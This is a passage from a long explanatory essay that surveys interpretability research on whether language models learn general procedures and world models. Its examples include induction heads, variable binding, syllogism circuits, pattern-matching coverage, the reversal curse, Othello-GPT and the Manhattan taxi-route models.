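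The critics may be right about the word, but we can know that an ability came from the data without knowing how it works. Nanda and colleagues' network trained only on examples of modular addition, so its ability clearly came from them. Yet the network first memorised the answers and later calculated them, even though the training data stayed the same.

### Following names and values

Researchers have found a procedure in many language models that is simpler than modular addition and closer to language. It continues sequences that have occurred before. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more probable. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more probable. It relies on a head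 in an earlier layer, which records at each token which token came before it.

The rule applies whatever the tokens are. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens, which no model could have memorised. The heads form early in training, at the same time as models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that switching off induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing on artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but still did better than chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. Olsson and colleagues suspect that induction heads produce most learning from context in large models too, but their evidence is mainly correlational.

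Programming and logic depend not only on copying what came next but also on keeping track of which name stands for which value, which cognitive scientists call variable binding. They have long disagreed about whether neural networks can do this without a component built for it. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on 450,000 short programs. Each program had 16 lines that each set a letter to a digit or to another letter, and a final line that named the letter whose value the network had to give. If the program includes b = 8, q = b and z = q, the value of z is 8. The network had to trace as many as four such steps and ignore other chains of assignments, some of which branched off the right one.

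Training went through three phases. At first the network learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. It then jumped to 56% by using shortcuts, mainly giving the number on the first line, where long chains often begin. Finally it reached more than 99.9% on new programs, whatever the length of the chain and wherever the answer was.

To see how it did this, Wu and colleagues copied each program and changed the number at the start of the chain, for example from b = 8 to b = 3. While the network processed the original program, they replaced part of its internal state with the corresponding part from the copy. If the output changed from 8 to 3, that part had been carrying the value. This let them follow the value from b = 8 to the line q = b and then to z = q, reaching later lines in later layers. One attention head carried out both the second and third steps,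 which suggests that the network repeats the same operation instead of using a separate method for each chain length.

The network also kept names and numbers in separate parts of its internal state. Swapping only the part for numbers changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the part for names did so in 87%. This resembles a computer's memory, in which a program can look up whatever is stored at a given address, although nobody had designed the network to work that way.

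In Shea's terms, this is a content-independent computation, because the same letter can have any value and appear anywhere in the chain. But the only names tested were the 26 letters the network had trained on, so we don't know whether it could handle a new one. No chain was longer than four steps, and in four-step programs the researchers lost track of the value after the second step. Each step takes place in a later layer, so the method must also fail beyond some chain length.

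Some shortcuts remained. When the answer was on the first line, the network still usually sent that number straight to the end, and the general method overrode this only when the shortcut would have given the wrong answer. A textbook symbolic system wouldn't keep an old shortcut running alongside its general rule, though Fodor and Pylyshyn might still say that the network had simply implemented the kind of symbolic system they had in mind. A tester who saw only programs that the network solved with the shortcut would conclude that it matched superficial patterns, and would be right about those programs.

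### A syllogism circuit that beliefs can override

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for a content-independent procedure in GPT-2 Medium, a small model trained on ordinary text. They gave it arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared its scores for C, the right answer, and B, the obvious wrong one.

Some of the model's heads, much like induction heads, promote B because "A are B" has already occurred in the text. Other heads respond to B's appearance in both premises. A further head then suppresses B, and later heads carry C to the end of the sentence, where the model favors it over B. When Kim and colleagues disabled these heads, the model lost its preference for C, but it kept that preference when they disabled all the other heads instead. The circuit also worked with numbers in place of letters, and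 with "Each A is B" in place of "All A are B".

With real words, the circuit was still necessary, but it was sufficient only for arguments with true premises, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." For arguments with false premises, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond", the circuit alone could not restore the model's full performance. Kim and colleagues think that heads carrying knowledge about the world interfere with the circuit. To test this, they changed only the subject of the argument ("men" or "pilots"), which doesn't affect the logic. The change had almost no effect on average with letters, but with real words it weakened the model's preference for the right answer, though the size of the effect varied considerably between arguments.

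This may partly explain why models, like people, reason worse when logic and belief conflict. A model can have a content-independent circuit and still give answers that depend on content, so these errors don't show that the circuit is missing.

The circuit does not give the model a general grasp of logic either. Unlike a logician, it reaches the right answer by suppressing a wrong one. Across 15 valid forms of syllogism, GPT-2 Medium's accuracy ranged from 4% to 84%. The circuit was both necessary and sufficient for all four forms on which the model scored above 60%, but not for most of the other 11. Kim and colleagues found similar mechanisms in several other models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, including versions of Llama and Pythia. In larger GPT-2 models, the contributions of individual attention heads were harder to separate.

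### What small models can show

The clearest of these results come from networks trained on a single task. A language model can lower its loss in many ways besides learning a general method for one task, such as memorising common cases, so it might never come under enough pressure to find one. Even Nanda and colleagues' single-task networks needed weight decay to find a general method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also reports that different training settings lead to different circuits, even for modular addition, but argues that these circuits share one abstract algorithm.

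The small models show that a transformer trained only to predict the next token can learn a procedure that gives correct answers for cases that were not in its training data. The training objective therefore doesn't rule out such procedures, but these results don't show that a chatbot uses one for any particular task.

Some of the same mechanisms appear in models trained on ordinary text. Besides induction heads and the syllogism circuit, Wu and colleagues cite research on how such models keep track of which attribute belongs to which person or thing. Sufficiently large models in the Llama and Pythia families attach matching vectors to the two, and these vectors still work when researchers move them between tasks. But these are also fairly small models by current standards, and the tasks are simple. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to explain a one-layer network. For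 larger models, researchers have to show separately for each ability that training built a computation, as they have tried to do for ordinary addition and for planning rhymes.

### If every computation counts as a pattern

Someone could accept all of this and still say that the networks match patterns. Olsson and colleagues describe induction heads as completing patterns. Even the modular addition network ends with something like pattern recognition in the old sense, because it compares its calculated angle with the angles of all 113 possible answers and gives the highest score to the one that fits best.

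But the network first had to calculate the angle it compares from the two inputs, and for a new sum there was no stored answer to find. That calculation can also be called a pattern, since any regular relation between inputs and outputs can. By that definition, a pocket calculator and a person doing long division match patterns too. The description is then true of everything that computes, so it gives no reason to expect a language model to fail where a calculator would succeed.

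It also hides differences that researchers can measure. The modular addition network gave the right answers to its training sums both early and late in training, but only the later version could do new sums. Removing five frequencies would ruin the later version and barely affect the earlier one. Saying that both versions match patterns doesn't explain these differences, but we would expect them if the earlier version memorised answers and the later one used angles on a circle. Similarly, Wu and colleagues' network used a shortcut for some programs and followed the chain for others. To predict which programs it would get wrong halfway through training, you have to know which method it was using.

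## What pattern matching can and cannot do when it is defined exactly

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition of pattern matching narrow enough to test. Researchers can use it to work out in advance which new inputs a pattern matcher can handle, and it depends only on the training data, not on the kind of network.

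### Swaps and coverage

Suppose a learner sees inputs of three tokens, each with a single token as its output. A hidden rule produces the output t in two steps:

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

The function f₁ turns the first two tokens into an intermediate token, which the learner never sees. Then f₂ combines that token with the third. Both functions are arbitrary lookup tables. With five tokens, A to E, there are 125 possible inputs, and the learner has seen four of them.

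| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| A B A | C |
| C D A | C |
| A B B | D |
| D A C | B |

The first two inputs differ only in their opening pair and have the same output. Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally equivalent if they were observed in at least k shared contexts, where a context is the rest of the input, and swapping one for the other never changed the output in any of them. With k = 1, the pairs A B and C D are equivalent, because both give C when the last token is A.

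The learner has not seen the input C D B, but swapping C D for A B turns it into A B B, which the learner has seen, so the answer should be D. The coverage of a training set consists of the observed inputs and every input that a chain of such swaps links to one of them. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalising by these swaps, so a pattern matcher can handle C D B.

The learner can't handle D A B. Suppose f₁ gives E for D A, just as it does for A B and C D, so that the right answer is again D. The learner has seen D A only before C, and it has never seen A B or C D before C, so it has no evidence that D A behaves like the other two pairs. One more example, D A A with the output C, would provide that evidence.

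A higher k requires more evidence. With k = 2, even C D B would fall outside the coverage, because A B and C D share only one context. A low k is riskier because two fragments can agree once by coincidence.

### Random tables with 50 tokens

Chang and colleagues trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on this task with 50 tokens. They filled both tables at random and held out 30% of each table's entries from training. On test inputs that needed a held-out entry, accuracy stayed at about 2%, or one in 50, however long they trained.

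On the other test inputs, success depended on the number of shared contexts. For each input, the researchers found the highest k at which it was inside the coverage. With 10,000 training examples, the model soon learned inputs with a high k but improved late on those with a low k. One shared context was not enough in practice. A training set of 5,000 examples put all of these test inputs inside the coverage at k = 1, yet the models needed about 20,000 examples to get nearly all of them right.

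The network developed similar internal states for pairs with the same intermediate token, and the states were more similar when the pairs shared more contexts. Interventions confirmed that the output depended on these states. So the network had built a representation of a token it never saw, and used it to answer. The definition of pattern matching limits which inputs a model can handle but doesn't specify how the model handles them, so pattern matching in this sense is compatible with the view that training builds computations inside a model.

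No learner could have done much better than the 2% result. If an entry in a random table never affects the training data, the data contain no clue to it, and anyone would have to guess. Chang and colleagues used random tables to remove every regularity except the one they wanted to study. Ordinary text is full of other regularities, so their experiments can't show that large models are confined to pattern matching. Their method of computing coverage also requires inputs of a fixed length, so researchers can't apply it directly to a chatbot's training text.

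### How much data it takes

Chang and colleagues also proved how much data a pure pattern matcher needs. With n tokens, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of training examples that brings every combination of the table entries used in training inside the coverage is about

N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k grows. For k of 2 or more, smaller training sets can provably be insufficient.

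A rough count shows where the formula comes from. There are n² opening pairs and n intermediate tokens, so about n pairs share each intermediate token. If the training set contains N of the n³ possible inputs, it includes any given input with probability p = N/n³. Two pairs then have about np² contexts in common. When this number is small, the chance that they share at least k contexts is roughly (np²)^k. For swaps to link all n pairs, each pair needs about one such partner among the others:

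n × (np²)^k ≈ 1

This gives p ≈ n^(−0.5 − 0.5/k), and multiplying by n³ gives the formula for N.

To test the theory, the researchers varied the number of tokens, n, from 50 to 200 and looked for the smallest training set that let a model reach 99% accuracy. The size of that set grew as n^2.26, so doubling the number of tokens would require about 4.8 times as much data. The exponent was 2.13 for a model with 68 million parameters, 2.26 for one with 96 million and 2.28 for one with 1.5 billion.

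The result matches the theory only loosely, because nobody knows which k describes a real network and any exponent from 2 to 2.5 would have fitted. The stability across model sizes is more informative, because it suggests that a larger model doesn't make up for missing evidence when it can learn only from swaps.

### When one token matters twice

In another version of the task, the second token affects the output by two routes:

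t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₂, x₃)

Two pairs with the same intermediate token may now behave differently, because f₂ also depends directly on x₂. They are guaranteed to be interchangeable only if they also have the same x₂. Chang and colleagues call this problem path ambiguity. With 50 tokens, about 50 pairs share each intermediate token, but on average only one of them has any particular x₂, so few swaps remain.

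The models failed to master this task even with 50,000 training examples out of about 61,000 usable inputs, and the version with 1.5 billion parameters did no better. One model reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data. Its internal states still grouped pairs by the combination of intermediate token and x₂ rather than by intermediate token alone, so a researcher probing for only the intermediate token might not find it.

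Chain-of-thought training partly helped. The researchers trained models to write the intermediate tokens before the output, which turns a long problem into a series of single lookups. On a three-step version of the original task, the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76, and tasks with two, three and five steps then had nearly the same exponent. On the task with path ambiguity, accuracy rose but remained imperfect under training conditions that were enough for the original task, and the internal states still depended partly on x₂.

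Chang and colleagues suggest that path ambiguity may be one reason language models struggle with complex planning. But they were explaining results from older models, and the newest models that Corrêa and colleagues tested rival specialised planning programs. If path ambiguity does hinder planning, models can evidently overcome it.

### Two ways beyond the coverage

Chang and colleagues describe two other kinds of generalisation, which can handle inputs that swaps can't. First, a learner can use a property that holds for all of a function's inputs. For example, if it discovers that the order of two tokens never matters, it can infer the output for B A from the output for A B. Second, a learner can reuse an operation. If f₁ and f₂ are the same table, it can apply what it learns about the table in the first step to the second.

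Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add modulo 113. Replacing one number in a sum with another always changes the answer, so no two numbers are functionally equivalent, and the network's coverage contains only the sums it was trained on. Yet it got nearly all the other sums right by using the structure of addition. The network therefore does more than match patterns, as Chang and colleagues define pattern matching.

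Reusing an operation is harder for an ordinary transformer, at least within one forward pass. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied questions that take two steps to answer. For example, working out when Barack's wife was born requires combining "Barack's wife is Michelle" with "Michelle is born in 1964". They trained an eight-layer transformer on about 40,000 invented facts, along with many two-step combinations drawn from 95% of those facts.

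The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but until then its accuracy on new combinations of the same facts was no higher than 9.2%. It approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps, another case of grokking. The model had learned the remaining 5% of facts only individually, and its accuracy on questions that combined two of them was still zero after 2 million steps.

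This failure is more informative than the 2% on random tables, because the model had learned both facts and anyone who knew them could have combined them. Wang and colleagues traced it to where the model stores facts. The lower layers look up the first fact and the upper layers look up the second, so the upper layers need their own copy of any fact used in the second step. Training doesn't lead them to store a fact that never appeared in that step. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* by testing the steps separately. Their model could use a fact it had never seen in combination as the first step, but not as the second.

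The limit depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues trained a transformer to compare two people's ages, it also succeeded with facts it had never seen in a comparison. It could look up both ages at once in the same layers, so one copy of each fact was enough. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) adds that a general circuit can form without long training, and that delayed improvement doesn't always mean one has formed.

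If separate copies are the problem, running the same layers again should help. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues trained transformers that pass their output back through the same four layers. A model that used these layers only once failed completely on facts it had never seen in combination, and so did an ordinary model with eight separate layers. Models that used the four layers two or more times learned to combine such facts. With more repetitions, they could also follow chains of facts longer than any in training, though too many repetitions made their answers worse.

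Writing out the steps has a similar effect, since each new token takes another pass through the same weights. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply sequences of two to six random letter substitutions. On new sequences of the same length, models that gave only the final answer scored 0%, while models trained to write every intermediate result were almost always right. These step-by-step models did worse on sequences longer or shorter than those in training, or when substitutions appeared in unfamiliar positions, so they had not learned to reuse each operation at any length and in any position.

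Models that gave only the final answer could still appear to combine operations in new ways. Different sequences of operations such as sorting letters or picking the most common one often produce the same result. The models did well on a new sequence if training had included an equivalent one, and otherwise failed almost completely.

Pruthi and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a language model trained on ordinary text and code, to predict what programs would output. The model improved substantially when the training set included other programs that did the same job, but only slightly otherwise. This is some evidence that a real language model relies on such equivalences, though it is weaker than the evidence from the small models because the programs also differed in ways the researchers could not control.

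### The reversal curse

A learner that applied the rule "if A is B, then B is A" could answer questions about a fact in either direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often can't. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, including "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the training text put the name first, the model never produced the name when given the description, and it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. When the training text put the description first, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time.

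Chang and colleagues' definition predicts this failure, because seeing "A is B" gives no evidence that any swap leads to "B is A". But the training data included other facts in both orders, so the model could have learned that such facts are reversible. Models easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so the difficulty lies in using facts stored in the weights, not simply in logic.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap in questions about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

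Newer models have a smaller gap between direct and reverse recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. In multiple-choice tests, models did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones. They seem to have stored the connection but to have trouble recalling it in reverse. These scores don't show that the models infer one direction from the other, since their training text may state many of the facts both ways.

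In controlled experiments, *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that ordinary next-token training still produces the reversal curse, with accuracy near zero on reversed facts. Training the model to restore hidden parts of each sentence raised accuracy to 99.5% on a simple artificial test, but only to 45% on facts about invented celebrities. Accuracy fell back to zero when training never required the model to restore the first name. The model's internal states for the two directions also showed little sign of a special connection. It had apparently learned each direction as a separate fact, without learning that one implies the other.

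A reasoning model can work around the problem by recalling facts in the direction it learned them. In an example from *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), a model has to name the person who matches a description. In its chain of thought, it lists one name after another, describes several of the people, and rejects those who don't match. This takes many more tokens than recalling the name directly, but it doesn't require the model to have stored the fact in reverse.

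## Whether models represent the things that text describes

A network can apply general procedures to tokens without representing what they describe. A chatbot that gives directions from a station to a museum might contain something like a map, or it might only have learned which directions tend to follow which. Philosophers disagree about whether a model's words mean anything, but researchers can look for such a map without settling that dispute.

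### How to test for a representation

According to Millière and Buckner, for a state inside a network to represent something, it must carry information about that thing, the network must use that information, and the state must be able to be wrong. A state can be wrong only if it has a function. Suppose that flies usually cause a certain state in a frog's brain, and that bees sometimes cause it too. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. But if its function is to detect flies, it is wrong when a bee causes it. Evolution can give a brain state a function by selecting it for what it does, and training might do the same for a state in a network.

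Subject-verb agreement is a convenient example. Suppose we suspect that a model records whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. We can collect the model's internal states for thousands of sentences and train a probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones. If the probe also works on new sentences, the states carry that information. The model might not use it, though, so the next step is an intervention that removes only the information about number. If the model then makes verb errors it didn't make before, it was relying on that information. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment with this result.

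We can test whether the model's internal state can be wrong by looking at its mistakes. Suppose the model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If the probe reads the subject as plural, and pushing the internal state towards singular makes the model write "is", the mistake probably came from the internal state wrongly representing the subject as plural.

A world model involves more than a record of one feature. On Millière and Buckner's minimal definition, the relations between its internal states match the relations between things in the world, and the system's success depends on the match. This requires only local correspondence, in which each part of the record matches the right part of the world. Global consistency is a stronger requirement, because the parts must also fit together. On a consistent city map, for example, two routes to the same corner end at the same place. The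 most demanding kind of world model also supports simulation, which means working out what an action would lead to without taking it.

### Othello from lists of moves

The best-known evidence comes from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc's colour therefore depends on moves elsewhere on the board, often long after a player placed it.

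In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from a list of the earlier moves. Each of the 60 squares that start empty had its own token. They did not give the network a board, the rules, or any indication of which squares were adjacent. Before training, its top prediction was an illegal move 93.29% of the time. This rate fell to 0.01% for a version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and to 5.17% for a version trained on roughly 110,000 championship games.

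To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible first moves, removed every game that opened with it, and retrained the network. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the internal states whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted numbers, misclassified at least 20% of squares. A more flexible probe, itself a small neural network, misclassified only 1.7%. Because a flexible probe might compute the board from a record of the moves, Li and colleagues also tried it on an untrained network. Its error rate there was about 26%, which suggests that its accuracy on the trained network came mostly from what that network had learned.

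In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that a simpler, linear probe can read the board if it classifies each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. Its accuracy reached 99.6%, compared with 75% for black and white. The rule for a legal move is the same for both players, so the colours themselves are of little use to the network. A probe would have to reverse its answers every turn to recover the colours, which a linear probe can't do.

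Interventions showed that the network uses this record. Li and colleagues changed the internal states so that the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour. They then counted how many legal moves on the altered board the network failed to predict and how many illegal ones it predicted. Across 1,000 positions, it averaged 0.12 of these errors, while its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 on the same altered boards. It averaged only 0.06 errors even on altered boards that no legal game could produce, so it can't have relied on having seen similar positions. Nanda and colleagues got much the same result by adding a single vector at each layer, and they could also erase a disc from the record.

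Other models can learn the Othello board too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and recovered the board's layout with up to 99% accuracy. They also found that the models had learned very similar features.

### A bag of heuristics

A network with an accurate record of the board may still compute it in a messy way. According to Millière and Buckner, further research suggests that Othello-GPT has no single, succinct procedure for this. It seems to rely on a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that sometimes conflict but together usually give the right answer. For example, when the opponent has just played on A4, at the edge of the board, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, one neuron pushes the record of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to the opponent. This is often right, since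 the move may have captured discs along that line, but later layers have to correct it when it is wrong. The rule doesn't carry over to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board, so the network needs other rules there.

A person would learn one rule about trapping discs and apply it everywhere, updating the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need as many layers as the game has moves to update the board this way, and Othello-GPT has only eight. They also found that in the second half of a game, the network often computed all the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the full board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a shortcut may be enough to identify them without the full board. Interventions on late positions worked almost as well as before, so the network still used its record of the board.

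### The streets of Manhattan

Predicting legal moves is, by itself, weak evidence that a model has a consistent world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven has no information about the board. But if each column can hold 1,000 discs, the model predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

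Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. A transformer trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. Almost every turn it predicted was legal, and a probe could identify the current intersection 91% of the time.

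The network nevertheless failed a test of consistency. Two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination should have the same possible continuations, but the network treated such pairs alike only 10% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the maps implied by their networks' routes, the maps contained streets with impossible directions and streets that would have had to pass over others. Adding random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the networks' errors produced a map that looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional random errors don't explain the result.

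They then replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones to simulate detours. They also ran these tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT. The table shows how often each network recognised that two sequences led to the same situation, and how often it completed a legal route or game when they replaced different shares of its moves.

| Training data | Same situation recognised | No detours | 1% replaced | 10% replaced | 50% replaced |
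|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Manhattan, random routes | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Othello, championship games | 0% | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% |
| Othello, random games | 98% | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

Millière and Buckner cite the heuristics as a reason to doubt that Othello-GPT's world model is globally consistent. But the heuristics come from an analysis of the version trained on random games, which passes these consistency tests almost perfectly. Many local rules can evidently produce consistent behaviour together, so a network may pass a consistency test even if a search finds no single, simple procedure inside it.

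The networks that failed had trained on sensible choices, which leave out most possible situations. For example, a driver on the shortest route never has to recover from a wrong turn. Random routes and games cover far more situations, but the random training sets were also many times larger, so these results don't show how much of the difference comes from variety rather than quantity.

The training objective may matter as well. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) argues that next-token prediction mainly makes a network's internal states similar for sequences that have the same next token. Training the network to predict several tokens ahead also makes them similar for sequences that reach the same place later, which should make its map more consistent. But it can also introduce illegal shortcuts,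 which are steps that don't exist on the real map. If training includes the routes A to C to E and B to D to E, the internal states for C and D become similar because both lead to E, and the network gives some probability to a step from A to D. Zhong and colleagues reduced this problem by also training the predicted internal states to match the states that the network reaches at each later step. They report that this made networks more robust on the Manhattan routes.

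Vafa and colleagues found inconsistency in language models too. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it judged further clues consistently only 21% of the time. A single inconsistent judgement counted as a failure. Newer models may do better than GPT-4.

### Orbits without Newton's law

A network could keep track of every position and still miss the law behind the motion. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for much else:

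F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. They expected a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics to learn this from limited data, but the predicted forces were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted these predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When a model was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

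Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the underlying law. But the training task didn't require Newton's law, because the simulations left out the planets' pull on one another. Each planet therefore followed an ellipse, and Kepler's description was enough to predict its path. Vafa and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned a network to output the Othello board. It often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. Their networks seemed to keep the distinctions that mattered for predicting the next token and lose many of the others.

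Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the orbit network received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 tokens, with no indication that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring positions. The network learned only a rough map of space (R² of 0.86 with a linear probe), which made distances hard to calculate. Transformers that received the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with noise added during training, learned to fit ellipses. When they were also limited to the most recent positions, they developed internal representations of forces. Liu and colleagues describe these changes as simple and general, though they already knew which law they were looking for. Their result does show that the original failure was not a fixed limit of transformers.

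### Places, dates and blocks

Ordinary text describes many things, so a language model's record of any one of them is harder to find. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran place names through Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They saved the internal state at the last token of each name and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same for dates, such as the release dates of songs, books and films, and found that the models encode both locations and dates. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) applied a probe that can follow curves to these data and found structures for time and space in the smallest Llama 2 model. The data included the release dates of 29,503 works and the locations of 17,381 places in the mainland United States.

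These models learned from text that people wrote about real places, so it isn't surprising that the text contains information about where those places are. To show that a model uses its map, researchers would have to change a city's position in the model's internal states and check whether the model's answers about distances and directions changed to match.

It is also unclear what would make such a state wrong. Next-token prediction rewards a model for matching its training text, including the errors in it, so a false record of a city's location might be doing what training selected it to do. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Mollo and Millière that post-training supplies a standard for correctness. On this argument, when people reward accurate answers, training selects internal states for being accurate about the world. If so, a model could acquire representations of the world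 without a camera or a body.

Models also have to keep track of things that a text has only just introduced, which is called entity tracking. If Ann has a red cup and Ben has a blue one, answering a question about Ben's cup requires a record of which colour goes with which person. The matching vectors that Wu and colleagues mention in Llama and Pythia models provide this record. Because the vectors still work in a new task, they are evidence that the models use this information as well as contain it, though only for simple relations. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which two language models, fine-tuned on artificial stories and instructions, encoded the situation described at least weakly.

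Planning requires a model to track a situation as its own actions change it. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on plans for Blocksworld and a simple delivery problem. The Blocksworld training problems had three to five blocks. Some models trained on optimal plans, some on random sequences of legal moves, and some on random sequences that never returned to an earlier arrangement.

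In every group, linear probes distinguished valid next moves from invalid ones almost perfectly. They also detected whether the planner's arm was empty, but did poorly at identifying which block was on which, so the models' representation of the puzzle was at best partial. Emami and colleagues also checked whether the models gave every valid next move a higher probability than every invalid one.

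| Blocksworld training plans | Valid moves all ranked higher | Goal reached, 3–5 blocks | Goal reached, 6 blocks | No invalid moves, 6 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% | 97% | 0% | 72% |
| Random, no repeats | 36% | 99% | 53% | 53% |
| Optimal | 9% | 100% | 59% | 64% |

Emami and colleagues conclude that training on a wider range of situations generally leads to a better world model, but the models trained on ordinary random plans were best at ranking valid moves, even though their training covered fewer distinct situations than the plans without repeats. With six blocks, most of the plans these models produced contained no invalid move, but none reached the goal. They had apparently learned the rules but not how to reach the goal. The models trained on optimal plans had learned to predict the best move, so they gave little probability to valid moves that didn't help, even though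 their internal states distinguished these from invalid ones.

A researcher who looked only at the probabilities would therefore underestimate what these models had learned. The probes could overestimate it, because Emami and colleagues did not intervene to test whether the models used the information the probes found.

### Simulating what would happen

None of these experiments shows a model trying out actions internally before choosing one. Othello-GPT uses its record of the board to predict the next move, but Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that it plays out several possible sequences. It may have learned a direct mapping from each board to its legal moves. That would be enough for local correspondence and for the consistency of the version trained on random games, but it wouldn't be simulation.

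The computer scientist Yann LeCun emphasises simulation. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) summarises a 2022 paper in which LeCun contrasted "word models" with "world models" and argued that predicting tokens can't produce the structured representations that planning needs. He proposed training systems to predict an abstract description of what they will observe after a given action. For example, a robot might predict where a cup will be after a push without predicting every pixel of the scene.

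Dubois replies that language models are already a special case of world models. In general, a world model has a set of possible states, a set of actions, and a rule for how each action changes the state. For a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is a choice of token, and the rule adds that token to the end:

T(s, a) = s followed by a

This is mathematically correct, but it does little to answer LeCun. The rule is trivial, and a program that chose tokens at random would fit the definition just as well. Everything a language model learns goes into choosing the next token, as Dubois acknowledges. Probes and interventions test whether that choice depends on a record of anything beyond the text.

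Dubois does cite that evidence, and it is the stronger part of the reply. Othello-GPT predicts only tokens, yet it has a record of the board, so LeCun can't infer from the form of a model's output that the model has no representation of the world. There is also evidence against LeCun's claim about planning, since the newest reasoning models rival specialised planning programs on puzzles described in text.

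Dubois agrees with LeCun that language models fall short of a system that can predict the effects of its actions and keep adjusting its plans as it acts. They disagree about how to build one. Dubois describes gradual steps away from next-token prediction, such as predicting several tokens at once or predicting the network's own next internal state, all of which models can still learn from ordinary text. LeCun's proposal requires recordings of actions and their results, and Dubois estimates that only about a billion such examples exist, compared with ten trillion tokens of text.

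Reasoning models may already have a partial substitute in their chain of thought, which Dubois suggests lets a model plan further ahead without any change to its design. A model that writes down the position of every block after each move is simulating the puzzle in text, whether or not it could do so within a single forward pass.

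## Whether models work out intermediate steps before they write

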